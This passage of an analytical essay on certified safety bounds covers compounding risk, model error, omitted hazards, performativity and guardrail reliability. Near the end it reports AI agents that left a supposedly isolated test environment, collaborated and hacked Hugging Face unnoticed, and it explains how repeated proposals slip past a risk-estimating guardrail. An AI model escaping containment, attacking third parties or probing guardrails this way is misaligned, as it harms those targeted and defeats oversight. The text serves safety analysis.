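A certified bound on the probability of failure can grow much faster than the probability itself, as the bound from the certificate $x^2$ did. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, give the general form of that bound. If a certificate is at least 1 on the unsafe states, at most $\eta$ on the initial states, and rises by at most $\beta$ per step on average, the probability of failure within $H$ steps is at most $\eta + \beta H$. One of their examples is a random walk that starts within 0.25 of the centre, moves with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step, and has to stay within 1 of the centre. Over ten steps, their polynomial certificate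 proves a safety probability of at least 82.75%, while the true figure is about 99%. Much of the gap comes from $\beta$, which has to be large enough for the worst state in the safe set but is added at every step, even when the system is in a much safer state.

### Staying safe forever

With Gaussian noise, no controller could keep the scalar system safe forever. Even if a controller returned the state to exactly zero before each disturbance, a disturbance of at least five standard deviations would push the system out of the safe region, and this has a probability of about 5.7 in 10 million at each step. At 20 steps per second, the system would more likely than not fail within 17 hours. The original system is at least this likely to fail at each step from any safe state, so its chance of surviving $N$ steps is at most $(1 - 5.7\times10^{-7})^N$, which tends to zero.

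The exception is a system with a safe region it can never leave. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, call such a region absorbing. They prove that, for a closed and bounded safe set and under a mild continuity condition, the chance of staying inside forever is zero from every state if and only if the set contains no absorbing region. Without such a region, the chance of staying inside falls at least geometrically over time. If no starting state has more than a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 steps, none has more than a 35% chance of lasting 10,000. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) extends the idea to systems with a choice of actions.

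If noise is limited, a system can have an absorbing region, which it never leaves once inside. For example, if no disturbance to the scalar system can exceed 0.4, the interval from −0.8 to 0.8 is absorbing, because the dynamics halve any deviation in it to at most 0.4 and the noise adds at most 0.4. The same argument works for any limit below 0.5. If the limit is above 0.5 and every disturbance up to it can occur, a run of large disturbances will eventually push the system out. The probability of staying safe forever drops from 100% to zero as the limit passes 0.5, even though the risk over the next hour may hardly change.

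*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* uses this fact to split the problem in two. The software first looks for a region that no disturbance within an assumed limit can push the system out of, and then bounds the probability of reaching that region safely within a fixed number of steps. Once inside, the system faces no further risk in the model, however long it runs. The second stage requires samples of the disturbance, while the first requires only its limit. An engineer might be able to justify such a limit for a motor's vibration, but justifying one for the wind would be much harder.

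### Tasks that end

The pendulum's 92.1% bound has no time limit and doesn't decay, because the certificate's value falls steadily on average, which forces every run to end. If the chance of failure at each step never exceeds $p$ while a task is running, the total risk is at most $p$ times the average number of steps.

Žikelić and colleagues allow the target to be empty. The certificate then can't keep falling by a fixed amount forever without going below zero, so an engineer can require only that it doesn't rise. With unbounded Gaussian noise, no such certificate can prove a positive probability of safety, because the true probability is zero.

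The guaranteed probability of success decays again if the task is repeated. If somebody nudges the pendulum to another point in the initial square after each success, the theorem applies each time, and the guaranteed probability of ten successes in a row is $0.921^{10}$, or 44%.

The uses of AI that Dalrymple and colleagues propose include translating a program into another language, which has an obvious end, and managing a data centre, which doesn't. A medical diagnosis also ends, but a hospital's diagnostic system would make thousands of them. A personal assistant that remembers earlier conversations and acts on its own initiative comes closer to running indefinitely.

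A task can have effects after it ends. A translated program may run for ten years, and an attacker could exploit a flaw in it at any point in that time. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the finished code to be free of specified classes of security vulnerabilities. A verifier can check that property when the task ends, without modelling the next ten years. Such a property is harder to find for an email that persuades somebody to make a bad investment.

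### Whether an agent's hazard stays constant

The formula $1-(1-p)^N$ assumes that the hazard stays at or below $p$ throughout the deployment. For AI agents, the available evidence concerns failure to complete tasks, which is usually harmless. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard explained the data then available well. He measured a task's length by how long it takes people, and an agent's half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Under this model, an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life. An agent with a ten-hour half-life would succeed 99.9% of the time only on tasks of up to 52 seconds, and would have a failure rate of one in a million only on tasks of a twentieth of a second.

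Ord has since changed his mind, concluding that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes this conclusion but argues that a curve of success against task length can't establish it, because the decline could come from differences between tasks. Suppose half the tasks have a hazard of 10% per step and the other half 0.1%. The average hazard starts at about 5%. After 50 steps it has fallen to about 0.15% because nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks, even though the hazard for each kind of task is unchanged. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of language-model agents making production decisions, reports a hazard that accelerates over a run. If so, a developer who measured $p$ in the first few steps and extrapolated would underestimate the risk of a long deployment.

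### Model error compounds too

Dalrymple and colleagues offer the correction $(1-\epsilon)^n$ for a model that is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step. This suits errors that can newly occur at each step. A 1% chance that the engineer used the wrong friction equation doesn't grow with $n$, because the equation is either right or wrong for the whole deployment.

A matching result holds when $\epsilon$ is the total variation distance between the model's prediction for the next state and the true distribution. Start the model and the real system in the same state. If their next-step distributions are within $\epsilon$ of each other, one can pair the random draws so that both move to the same next state with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. If they do, the argument repeats from there. The two runs therefore agree for all $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$, and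 an event can differ between them only if they separate. So

$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{real}}(\text{failure}) \;\le\; \mathbb{P}_{\text{model}}(\text{failure}) + 1-(1-\epsilon)^n,$$

and the added term is at most $n\epsilon$. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove this for a general class of Markov models and any property with a fixed time limit. They also show that the bound is tight, so it can't be improved without knowing more about the system.

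To claim a failure probability of one in a million over 1,000 steps, an engineer therefore needs $\epsilon$ to be about one in a billion, even if the model itself puts the risk at zero. At 20 steps per second, the requirement soon becomes absurd:

| Duration | Steps | Largest permitted $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds | 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ |
| 1 day | 1.7 million | $6 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| 1 year | 630 million | $1.6 \times 10^{-15}$ |

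The last figure is not far above the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

This bound is often very pessimistic. Raising the scalar system's noise from 0.2 to 0.25 changes each step by about 0.11 in total variation, so over ten steps the formula allows the risk to rise by up to 69 percentage points. The actual rise is at most half a point, because the two distributions differ mostly in the probability of harmless disturbances.

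In other cases the bound is exact. In the version of the system whose modelled disturbances never exceed 0.4, the engineer might have overlooked a gust of size 2 that occurs with probability $\epsilon = 10^{-9}$ per step. The gust always causes a failure, so the probability of failure over $n$ steps is exactly $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$. Half of such systems would fail within 13 months and all of them would fail eventually, although under the model none ever would. Tkachev and Abate give a general version of this argument, in which an arbitrarily small error per step reduces the probability of staying safe forever from 1 to 0. A claim of safety over an infinite horizon therefore depends on the model being exactly right about what can't happen.

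### Renewals, resets, discounting and budgets

An engineer could certify a system for three months at a time. At each renewal she can measure the noise again and check that the system is still in a permitted starting state, so she doesn't rely on a summer noise model in winter. Dalrymple and colleagues mention hardware that provably stops working after a set time, which would make renewal hard to skip. But the risk still adds up across periods. If each three-month certificate allows a 0.1% chance of failure, the forty certificates needed for ten years allow a 3.9% chance in total.

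Resetting the system to a known state helps if the hazard grows during a run. In the scalar system, the effect of the starting state fades within a few steps, so a reset to zero every ten steps would lower the risk by only about a sixth. For AI agents, there is disagreement about whether the hazard rises or falls during a task. Restarting the agent with an empty memory should make it safer if the hazard rises, but if it falls, frequent restarts would keep returning the agent to its most dangerous phase. A restart also doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending an email or deleting a database.

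Discounting, which gives later events less weight, is conservative for tasks with a target. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, multiplies each success by $e^{-\alpha\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the time taken to reach the target and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Each success then counts for at most 1, so the average can't exceed the true probability of success.

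Discounting failures has the opposite effect. With a discount of 1% per step, the scalar system's calculated failure probability is about 0.15%, although the system is certain to fail eventually. That figure is correct for a deployment that has a 1% chance of ending at each step, and so lasts 100 steps on average, but it is badly misleading for one meant to run for years.

A risk budget per period is the most useful of these remedies, because it allows the bound to weaken over time but limits how fast. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could set the permitted number of harmful events per year for each level of severity, which they call a societal risk curve. At 20 steps per second, a limit of one failure in 10,000 years of operation is about $1.6 \times 10^{-13}$ per step. The operator doesn't have to divide the budget evenly across steps. She could add up the certified risks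 of the actions taken so far, allow a few risky ones, and stop the system before the total exceeds the limit. The union bound still works if she chooses each action after seeing earlier results, provided that each action's bound holds given everything that has happened before it.

### Many copies at once

To use such a budget for an AI agent, we have to define a step. A sensible choice is one action that takes effect outside the agent, such as running a command, sending a message or making a payment, together with the response the agent observes. A step could also be a word or an hour, but the hazard must then be stated per word or per hour. If a task takes 100 actions, a risk of one in a million per task is a much stronger claim than one in a million per action.

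The number of steps also has to include those taken by every copy of the agent. If $M$ copies each take $N$ steps, the probability that any of them fails is at most $MNp$. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies, each taking 1,000 actions a day. At a risk of one in a million per action, the company should expect up to ten failures a day. To keep the chance of any failure in a year below 1%, the risk per action would have to be less than three in a trillion.

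The copies share the same weights, so we can't assume they fail independently. The union bound holds anyway, but it doesn't show how many copies could fail together. Suppose each of the 10,000 copies has a one in 10,000 chance of failing during the year. If the failures are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one, and more than a handful is very unlikely. If the copies can fail only together, because of a software update that trips them all, there is a 0.01% chance that all 10,000 fail at once. Both cases average one failure per year, but the second could be far worse if the copies control parts of the same power grid. A certificate for a single copy can't distinguish the two cases, but a risk curve that sets separate limits for small and large accidents would.

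Experiments could settle the dispute about hazards, at least for common failures. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points to repeated runs of the same task, which remove the differences between tasks. Developers would record the action at which each run fails and compare early hazards with late ones. At a hazard of one in 10,000 per action, 3,000 runs would produce about 30 failures during the first 100 actions. If the hazard had doubled by the thousandth action, the last 100 would produce more than 50, a clear difference. Running many copies side by side would also show how often they fail together. At a hazard of one in a million per action, the same experiment would take about 300,000 runs. For harms much rarer than that, developers would have to study near misses and assume that their frequency changes over time in the same way as that of the harms.

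## What a bound says about events the model cannot describe

All the failures counted so far are defined by the model's variables. The pendulum, for instance, fails when its angle and velocity enter the unsafe set. But suppose the motor overheats while holding the pendulum upright and sets fire to the workbench. The model has no variable for temperature, so it can't assign the fire any probability.

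Underestimating a gust is a different kind of error from leaving fire out of the model. The noise model for the two-dimensional system certified at 93.3% assigns zero probability to a disturbance of 0.02, and an engineer who thinks that is too low can change the number. To include fire, she has to think of it first, then add temperature to the state, write an equation for how it changes, extend the unsafe set and find a new certificate.

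### Why a wider noise model doesn't help

An ambiguity set allows many noise distributions instead of one, but under each of them the pendulum's dynamics still produce only an angle and a velocity. The bound therefore places no limit on the probability of a fire, however large the set is.

Widening the set of disturbance distributions can help when the model has a variable for the harm but not for its cause. If a cat jumps on the pendulum, the jump affects the angle like a large disturbance, so a set that allows pushes of that size covers it. A disconnected motor is harder to cover because it acts like a disturbance that cancels the controller's action at every step, whereas the distributions in the set describe independent draws. The engineer could allow such disturbances, but no controller can keep a pendulum upright against them, so the proof would give no useful bound.

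*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes an estimate that was wrong because it left out an unknown cause. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the rate at which it conducts heat to calculate its age as between 20 and 40 million years. Nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth. The modern figure is about 4.5 billion years, more than 100 times the top of his range.

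### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord and colleagues offer a way to allow for such omissions without having to describe them. Let $X$ be the catastrophe, $A$ the event that the safety argument is sound, and $\neg A$ the event that it is flawed, which has probability $f$. Then

$$P(X) = (1-f)\,P(X \mid A) + f\,P(X \mid \neg A).$$

A certificate bounds only $P(X \mid A)$, the risk if the argument is sound. Suppose that bound is one in a million, the engineer is 99.9% confident in the argument, and she thinks there is a 10% risk of catastrophe if it is flawed. The total is

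$$0.000001 \times 0.999 + 0.1 \times 0.001 \approx 0.0001,$$

or about one in 10,000. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a better proof makes hardly any difference:

| Proved bound | Confidence in the argument | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 10% | 1 in 91,000 |
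| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 |

The earlier calculation for an engineer who was 99% sure of her model assumed the worst case, that the system always fails if her model is wrong. The formula allows a less pessimistic assumption, but it requires a value for $P(X \mid \neg A)$.

The effect is most extreme for very small probabilities. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, once spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. Even if the argument for such a figure had only a one in a million chance of being flawed, and the risk of disaster given a flaw were only one in a million, the total risk would be $10^{-12}$, which is $10^{28}$ times higher than $10^{-40}$.

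Ord and colleagues argue that when a report claims a tiny risk, a flaw in the report probably means that the risk is higher, because almost any other value is higher. They agree that in general a flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose a report gives a risk of one in a billion and their method raises it to one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong, the estimate should still rise to about one in 10 million.

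### Where the two numbers could come from

To estimate the chance that an argument is sound, Ord and colleagues divide it into an adequate theory $T$, an adequate model $M$ and correct calculations $C$:

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

For the pendulum, the theory is Newtonian mechanics, the model is the equations of motion with their noise distribution, and the calculation is the verifier's run. A machine-checked proof mainly improves $P(C)$, which is worth doing because people make many mistakes. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that 1–2% of doses are wrong, and Ord and colleagues consider one error per 1,000 simple calculations a reasonable guess for risk analysts. A safety analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider took about 30 steps to reach a bound of two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would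 be 0.3%, more than a million times the bound. But checking the proof does not improve $P(M \mid T)$, the term that covers the temperature missing from the model.

Track records give a rough estimate of how often a whole argument is flawed. One study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best. Serious flaws must be more common, because many flawed papers are never retracted. There seems to be no comparable figure for the models behind certified bounds, and error rates in control engineering could be quite different from those in biomedicine.

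The risk of failure if the argument is flawed is even harder to estimate. For a pendulum, the engineer could use the failure rate of similar machines that have no certificate. If they fail in one run out of 200, 0.5% is a sensible starting point, but no such record exists for the first machine of its kind.

A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in its safety case. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived natural particle collisions, but anyone alive to make that argument must live on a planet that survived. Their corrected analysis put the risk below $10^{-12}$ per year, lower than the original bound. Ord and colleagues point out that the correction relies on further arguments that might also be flawed.

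In practice, both numbers will often come from expert judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who assessed the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on either. It argues that people who can't avoid a choice have to use imprecise and contested probabilities. That is a good reason to make the estimate, but the total is only as reliable as the judgement behind its largest term.

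The formula is probably most useful in reverse, starting from a target for total risk and working out what is needed to meet it. If the proved bound is one in a million and the risk is 10% if the argument is flawed, the engineer has to be 99.999% sure the argument is sound to claim a total risk of two in a million. Ord and colleagues did the same for the LHC, where the worst outcome would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive. If society accepts 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. They thought such a low figure needed its own argument.

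A second, independent argument can reduce the risk from a flaw in the first. The LHC's safety analysis gave three arguments that any black holes the collider made would be harmless. They should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, in which case we would already know they are harmless from those that cosmic rays create. Even if both claims were wrong, any black hole that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

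If two arguments each have a 0.1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the engineer's other figures, the total risk falls to 1.1 in a million. Two certificates for the same pendulum model wouldn't achieve this, since both leave out temperature. A better second argument would rely on a fuse that cuts the current before the motor can overheat.

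### When the true theory is missing

The Bayesian guardrail keeps many theories instead of one, but its theorems require the true theory to have a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing and the observations are independent, the posterior settles on the theories with the smallest relative entropy to the truth $\tau^*$. The relative entropy of a theory $\tau$ is

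$$D(\tau^* \,\|\, \tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau^*}\!\left[\log \frac{P_{\tau^*}(z)}{P_\tau(z)}\right],$$

where $z$ is an observation. It measures how much worse than the truth a theory is at predicting the data. The theories with the smallest value are therefore the best available predictors of the data, but they may be bad at predicting harm.

Suppose a household robot charges its battery every night and records each morning whether the battery is full. The guardrail assigns equal priors to two theories and has to evaluate a rapid charge, which the robot has never done.

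| | Battery full in the morning | Harm from a rapid charge |
|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 80% | 0% |
| Theory 2 | 50% | 10%: the robot runs flat on the stairs and somebody trips |
| Truth | 75% | 30%: the battery catches fire |

Neither theory has a variable for heat. The relative entropy is 0.007 for Theory 1 and 0.131 for Theory 2, so the data favour Theory 1. After 100 mornings, with the battery full on 75 of them, Theory 1 is about 230,000 times as probable as Theory 2. The posterior average risk of harm is then about one in 2.3 million. The more cautious rule from Proposition 4.5, with an $\alpha$ of 0.0005, drops Theory 2 and gives a bound of exactly zero. Even a rule that always kept both theories would give a bound of only 10%, a third of the true risk.

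With enough data, the guardrail could detect that Theory 1 fits badly. If the battery is full on 750 mornings out of 1,000 instead of the predicted 800, chance is an unlikely explanation. But the obvious fix is to add a theory that predicts 75%, and this theory would match the observed frequency exactly without including heat.

A recorded fire would rule out any theory that gave fires a probability of zero, so the problem is limited to harms that haven't happened yet or that the records leave out. Most of the catastrophes people worry about with advanced AI haven't happened yet.

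The later Predictor proposal from Bengio and colleagues has the same gap, because its guardrail withholds an answer only if the Predictor forecasts that the answer will cause harm.

### Specifications written for an old model

Suppose somebody notices the omission and gives the robot a new model that includes battery temperature. The safety specification refers to states of the old model, so it must be translated into states of the new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies this problem for an agent's goals. An ontology here is the set of states or objects in the agent's model.

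One of his examples is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If a quantum model replaces the agent's classical one, atoms may no longer appear in it as clearly defined objects. The goal is then undefined, and the agent can't plan until the goal is translated into the new model.

De Blanc's method uses two maps, one from the states of the new model to those of the old model and one back. Ideally, the maps would let either model simulate the other. To predict an action's effect in the new model, one could translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. A computer search adjusts both maps to minimize the error in such predictions, measured by relative entropy. The value of a new state is then the value of its translation under the old goal.

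He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, then learns it has five. The best of ten searches matched the ends of the two corridors and split the middle square of the longer one about equally between the two middle squares of the shorter one. As hoped, the translated goal was to stand at the right end of the longer corridor.

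De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and the computation is intractable for large ones. It also can't supply a judgement that the old specification lacked. If a robot with a cool battery and a robot with a burning one both translate to the old state "parked at the charger", the translated specification treats them alike, and somebody still has to add that fire is unacceptable.

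A goal defined in terms of sensor readings would not need translation, since the readings stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this approach because the readings are only a proxy for what people care about, and an agent might manipulate them.

### Completeness in nuclear risk assessment

Nuclear engineers call this the completeness problem. A probabilistic risk assessment lists the events that could start an accident, follows each through a tree of possible consequences, and adds up the probabilities of the bad outcomes. The total covers the whole risk only if the list of starting events is complete. The method has a check for missing outcomes, since the probabilities of everything that can follow a given event must add up to 1, but it has no similar check for missing starting events. If the engineers forget one, the calculated risk comes out too low.

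Ord and colleagues document a severe modelling omission in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear weapons test. The designers at Los Alamos allowed for a factor of two in predicting a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the device produced 15. They were experts who understood the relevant theory and knew how high the stakes were, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, where it killed one man.

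Nuclear regulators haven't abandoned these methods, even though the methods are incomplete. A handbook from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, cites *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, by Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, which says that engineers can and should use fault trees and event trees more widely. This seems right, because a tree can show which valve to replace first even if its estimate of the total failure probability is too low.

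### How much the replies achieve

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to overestimate what could happen, where that is feasible. This can work very well for causes the model omits, as long as they can act only through a known point of entry. If a program provably behaves correctly for every sequence of bytes that its network cable can deliver, the proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but not changes a technician makes after opening the case. Overestimation also doesn't help when the model omits a kind of harm. If the model cannot represent fire, none of its outcomes will include a fire, however pessimistic they are.

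In the most ambitious version of the proposal, the world model is a proven abstraction of the laws of physics. Such a model can describe a burning battery as an arrangement of particles. Dalrymple and colleagues would also require the system to stay within conditions where physicists know their theories are accurate. If anyone could build this, it would be a strong defence against the kind of mistake Kelvin made. The specification would still have to identify which arrangements of particles count as harm.

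A Bayesian could add a catch-all hypothesis that "something else is going on", but she has to decide what it predicts before she can update it. If it models each morning's record as a coin toss, it makes the same predictions as Theory 2 and loses weight just as fast. If it matches Theory 1 on ordinary nights and differs only about actions that the robot hasn't tried, it keeps its weight relative to Theory 1 indefinitely. With a weight of 0.1% and a 10% chance of harm, it adds one in 10,000 to the risk of every untried action, exactly as the flawed-argument formula does. This catch-all accounts for the doubt, but its weight and its chance of harm are both guesses. Under the cautious rule, which uses the worst plausible theory, the bound would be at least 10% for any untried action, and the robot might never be able to try one.

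Bengio and colleagues hope that guardrails can eventually use partial theories, similar to the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong. This could remove the need for a single theory that is right about everything. "Batteries can catch fire" is one such partial theory, and a system trained on most of what people have written would have learned it. This is the most promising reply for familiar hazards. It helps less with hazards that nobody has described, and powerful AI could create some of those.

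An anomaly monitor can detect an event that the model left out only if the event affects something the monitor measures. A monitor that compares the pendulum's motion with the model's predictions would soon detect a disconnected motor. It would miss an overheating motor that still works normally, because the motion doesn't change. Detecting the heat takes a thermometer, which a designer would install only after thinking of overheating. Monitors for AI agents have the same weakness. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a test environment that the company had assumed was isolated and spent several days hacking the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the attack. OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging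 Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was unaware of the attack while it was happening.

Dalrymple and colleagues' third criterion requires the world model to cover every effect relevant to the specification, so it is only as good as the specification. If the specification covers only angles and velocities, the motor's temperature is irrelevant until it affects them, and a model that omits fire meets the criterion. A specification that forbids all harm to people makes nearly everything relevant, and nobody can list all the effects the model would have to cover.

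### Measuring how much is missing

Before deploying a system, engineers could estimate how many hazards they have missed. Suppose two teams list hazards separately, one finds 40 and the other 50, and 20 appear on both lists. If the teams search independently and all hazards are equally easy to find, there are about $40 \times 50 / 20 = 100$ in total. Together the teams have found 70, so both have missed about 30. The real number is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

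After deployment, developers could record every failure and near miss, and note whether the model had a variable for what went wrong. They could then estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind by a standard statistical method, dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of failures. If 100 failures include eight kinds that have occurred only once, the chance is about 8%. Ord and colleagues similarly recommend checking a risk estimate against smaller, more common accidents, though catastrophes may have different causes.

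Such records could largely settle the question for machines that do the same job for years. If new kinds of failure became steadily rarer, engineers would have evidence that the second term of the formula is small. An open-ended agent could fail in new ways on each new task. If new kinds of failure kept appearing at the same rate after years of use, the sceptics would be right that a bound over a fixed list of variables covers too little of the risk.

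## What happens when the agent changes the world the bound assumed

A certificate for a closed-loop system accounts for what the controller does to the state. If the pendulum's motor pushes too hard, the equations give the new angle, and the proof covers whatever follows. But the proof assumes that the rule $f$ that determines the next state is the same whichever controller is running and however long it has been running.

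A pendulum obeys this assumption, but people may not. If human drivers grow more aggressive around autonomous cars, as in the example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the same manoeuvre by the same car leads to different results a year later. This effect is called performativity. Deploying a policy changes the process that the engineer certified it against, so the dynamics depend on the policy $\pi$ as a whole:

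$$x_{t+1} = f_\pi(x_t, \pi(x_t), w_t)$$

An engineer could in principle turn this back into an ordinary closed-loop problem by adding each driver's aggressiveness to the state, with an equation for how it responds to nearby cars. The usual proof would then cover it. But she would need that equation before deployment, when nobody has data on how people behave around the new car.

### Retraining until the data stop moving

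*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard theory of performativity. In one of its examples, a bank predicts which customers will default on a loan. It charges a high interest rate to those it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. The bank's model therefore affects the data that the bank later uses to judge it.

They describe this with a distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. The usual response to shifting data is to retrain. The bank deploys a model, collects the new data, fits the best model to them, and repeats:

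$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the data point $Z$. A model is performatively stable if it is already the best model for the data it causes, so retraining returns the same model.

Retraining converges to a stable model if people's responses to the model are weak enough. Let $\varepsilon$ be the furthest the data distribution can move, in Wasserstein distance, per unit of change in the model. Let $\beta$ bound how fast the slope of the loss can change, and let $\gamma > 0$ be the least curvature of the loss. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining two models multiplies the distance between them by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, this factor is below 1, so the distance shrinks every round and retraining converges to a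 single stable model. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least one half and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever.

### A bound that people respond to

The same reasoning applies to a certified risk. Suppose other drivers swerve and overtake more around cars they consider dangerous, so that when a company announces a certified crash risk of $p$, the real risk becomes

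$$0.01 + 0.5\,p.$$

The engineer first certifies 1%, which was correct before anyone reacted. Once people react, the real risk rises to 1.5%, so her bound is false. She measures the new behaviour and certifies 1.5%, and the risk rises to 1.75%. As she repeats this, her figures approach 2%, the only value the formula leaves unchanged.

She could also have announced 2% at the start. Any announced risk of 2% or more stays true after people respond, because $0.01 + 0.5p$ is then no greater than $p$. A valid bound is therefore still possible under performativity, but it has to allow for the response. The size of the allowance depends on the slope, which is 0.5 here. A slope of 0.9 raises the lowest valid bound to 10%. With a slope of 1.5, no announced risk below 100% would be true. The risk grows at every round, from 1% to 2.5% to 4.75%, and reaches 100% at the ninth.

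People might instead take more chances around cars they consider safe. If the real risk is $0.03 - 1.5p$, where $p$ is the announced risk, the engineer's successive figures swing up and down by growing amounts. But any announced risk of 1.2% or more is still a valid bound, because the real risk is then no higher than the announced one. An engineer may therefore be able to find a valid bound even where retraining fails.

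In practice she wouldn't know the formula and would have to estimate the slope from how people respond to the real system. If she underestimates it, the bound will be false. For example, if she assumes a slope of 0.5 and announces a bound of 2%, but the actual slope is 0.7, the risk is 2.4%.

### Agents that act in sequence

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the theory to agents that take many actions in a row. Both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states depend on the deployed policy. Its examples are recommender systems, which change who uses a platform and how, and autonomous vehicles, which change how pedestrians and other drivers behave.

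"Performative Reinforcement Learning" proves that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the agent's objective includes a strong enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. For an environment with 100 states, a discount factor of 0.9, and transition probabilities that respond only slightly to the policy (a sensitivity of 0.01), the theorem requires a penalty weight above 600 million, although the total discounted reward can't exceed 10 if the reward per step is at most 1. An agent trained this way would almost ignore its task. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may well converge with a much weaker penalty.

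A stable policy may also be worse than an unstable one. Mandal and colleagues give an example with two actions, $a$ and $b$, where using $a$ more often makes $a$ less rewarding and $b$ more rewarding. Always choosing $b$ is stable and can earn 0.5 per step, while choosing $a$ 25% of the time earns 0.525. Similarly, a fleet of cars could settle on the driving style that best responds to how people now drive, even though another style would have led people to drive more safely. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all earlier work in this field had aimed only for stable policies.

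People also take time to adjust. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models an environment that depends on its own previous dynamics as well as on the deployed policy. In such an environment, a safety test can end before the change is complete. If drivers move a tenth of the remaining way towards their eventual habits each month, a one-month trial shows only a tenth of the change, and a year-long trial still misses more than a quarter.

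### An agent that searches finds the model's errors

A planner can also make a model's risk estimates wrong without changing the world. In an earlier example, a model's risk estimate was badly wrong for one plan in 1,000, and the planner picked that plan because it looked best. The same problem arises when every error is modest.

Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 actions that all have the same true risk, and the model estimates each risk with an independent, normally distributed error. The action that looks safest is simply the one with the luckiest error. On average, the model underrates its risk by about 3.2 standard deviations. If a typical error is a factor of three (a standard deviation of half a power of ten), the chosen action looks about 40 times safer than it is:

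| Actions considered | Average error for the one that looks safest | Factor by which the model underrates its risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 |
| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations | 6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 standard deviations | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 standard deviations | 270 |

A more capable agent considers more actions, so the same model becomes less reliable when a better planner uses it. This effect grows slowly if the model's errors are normally distributed, but much faster if very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

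A guardrail that blocks risky actions has this weakness too. Suppose every action has a 1% risk and the guardrail allows only those with an estimated risk below 0.1%. With the same errors, about one action in 44 passes by luck. Even without intending to deceive anyone, an agent that keeps proposing new actions until one passes will need about 44 attempts, and the action it takes will have ten times the allowed risk.

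Real actions differ in risk, so a search also finds some that are truly safer. If the true risks vary as much as the errors do, the best-looking of 1,000 actions appears about 200 times safer than a typical one but is really about 14 times safer. Its estimated risk is therefore too low by a factor of about 14.

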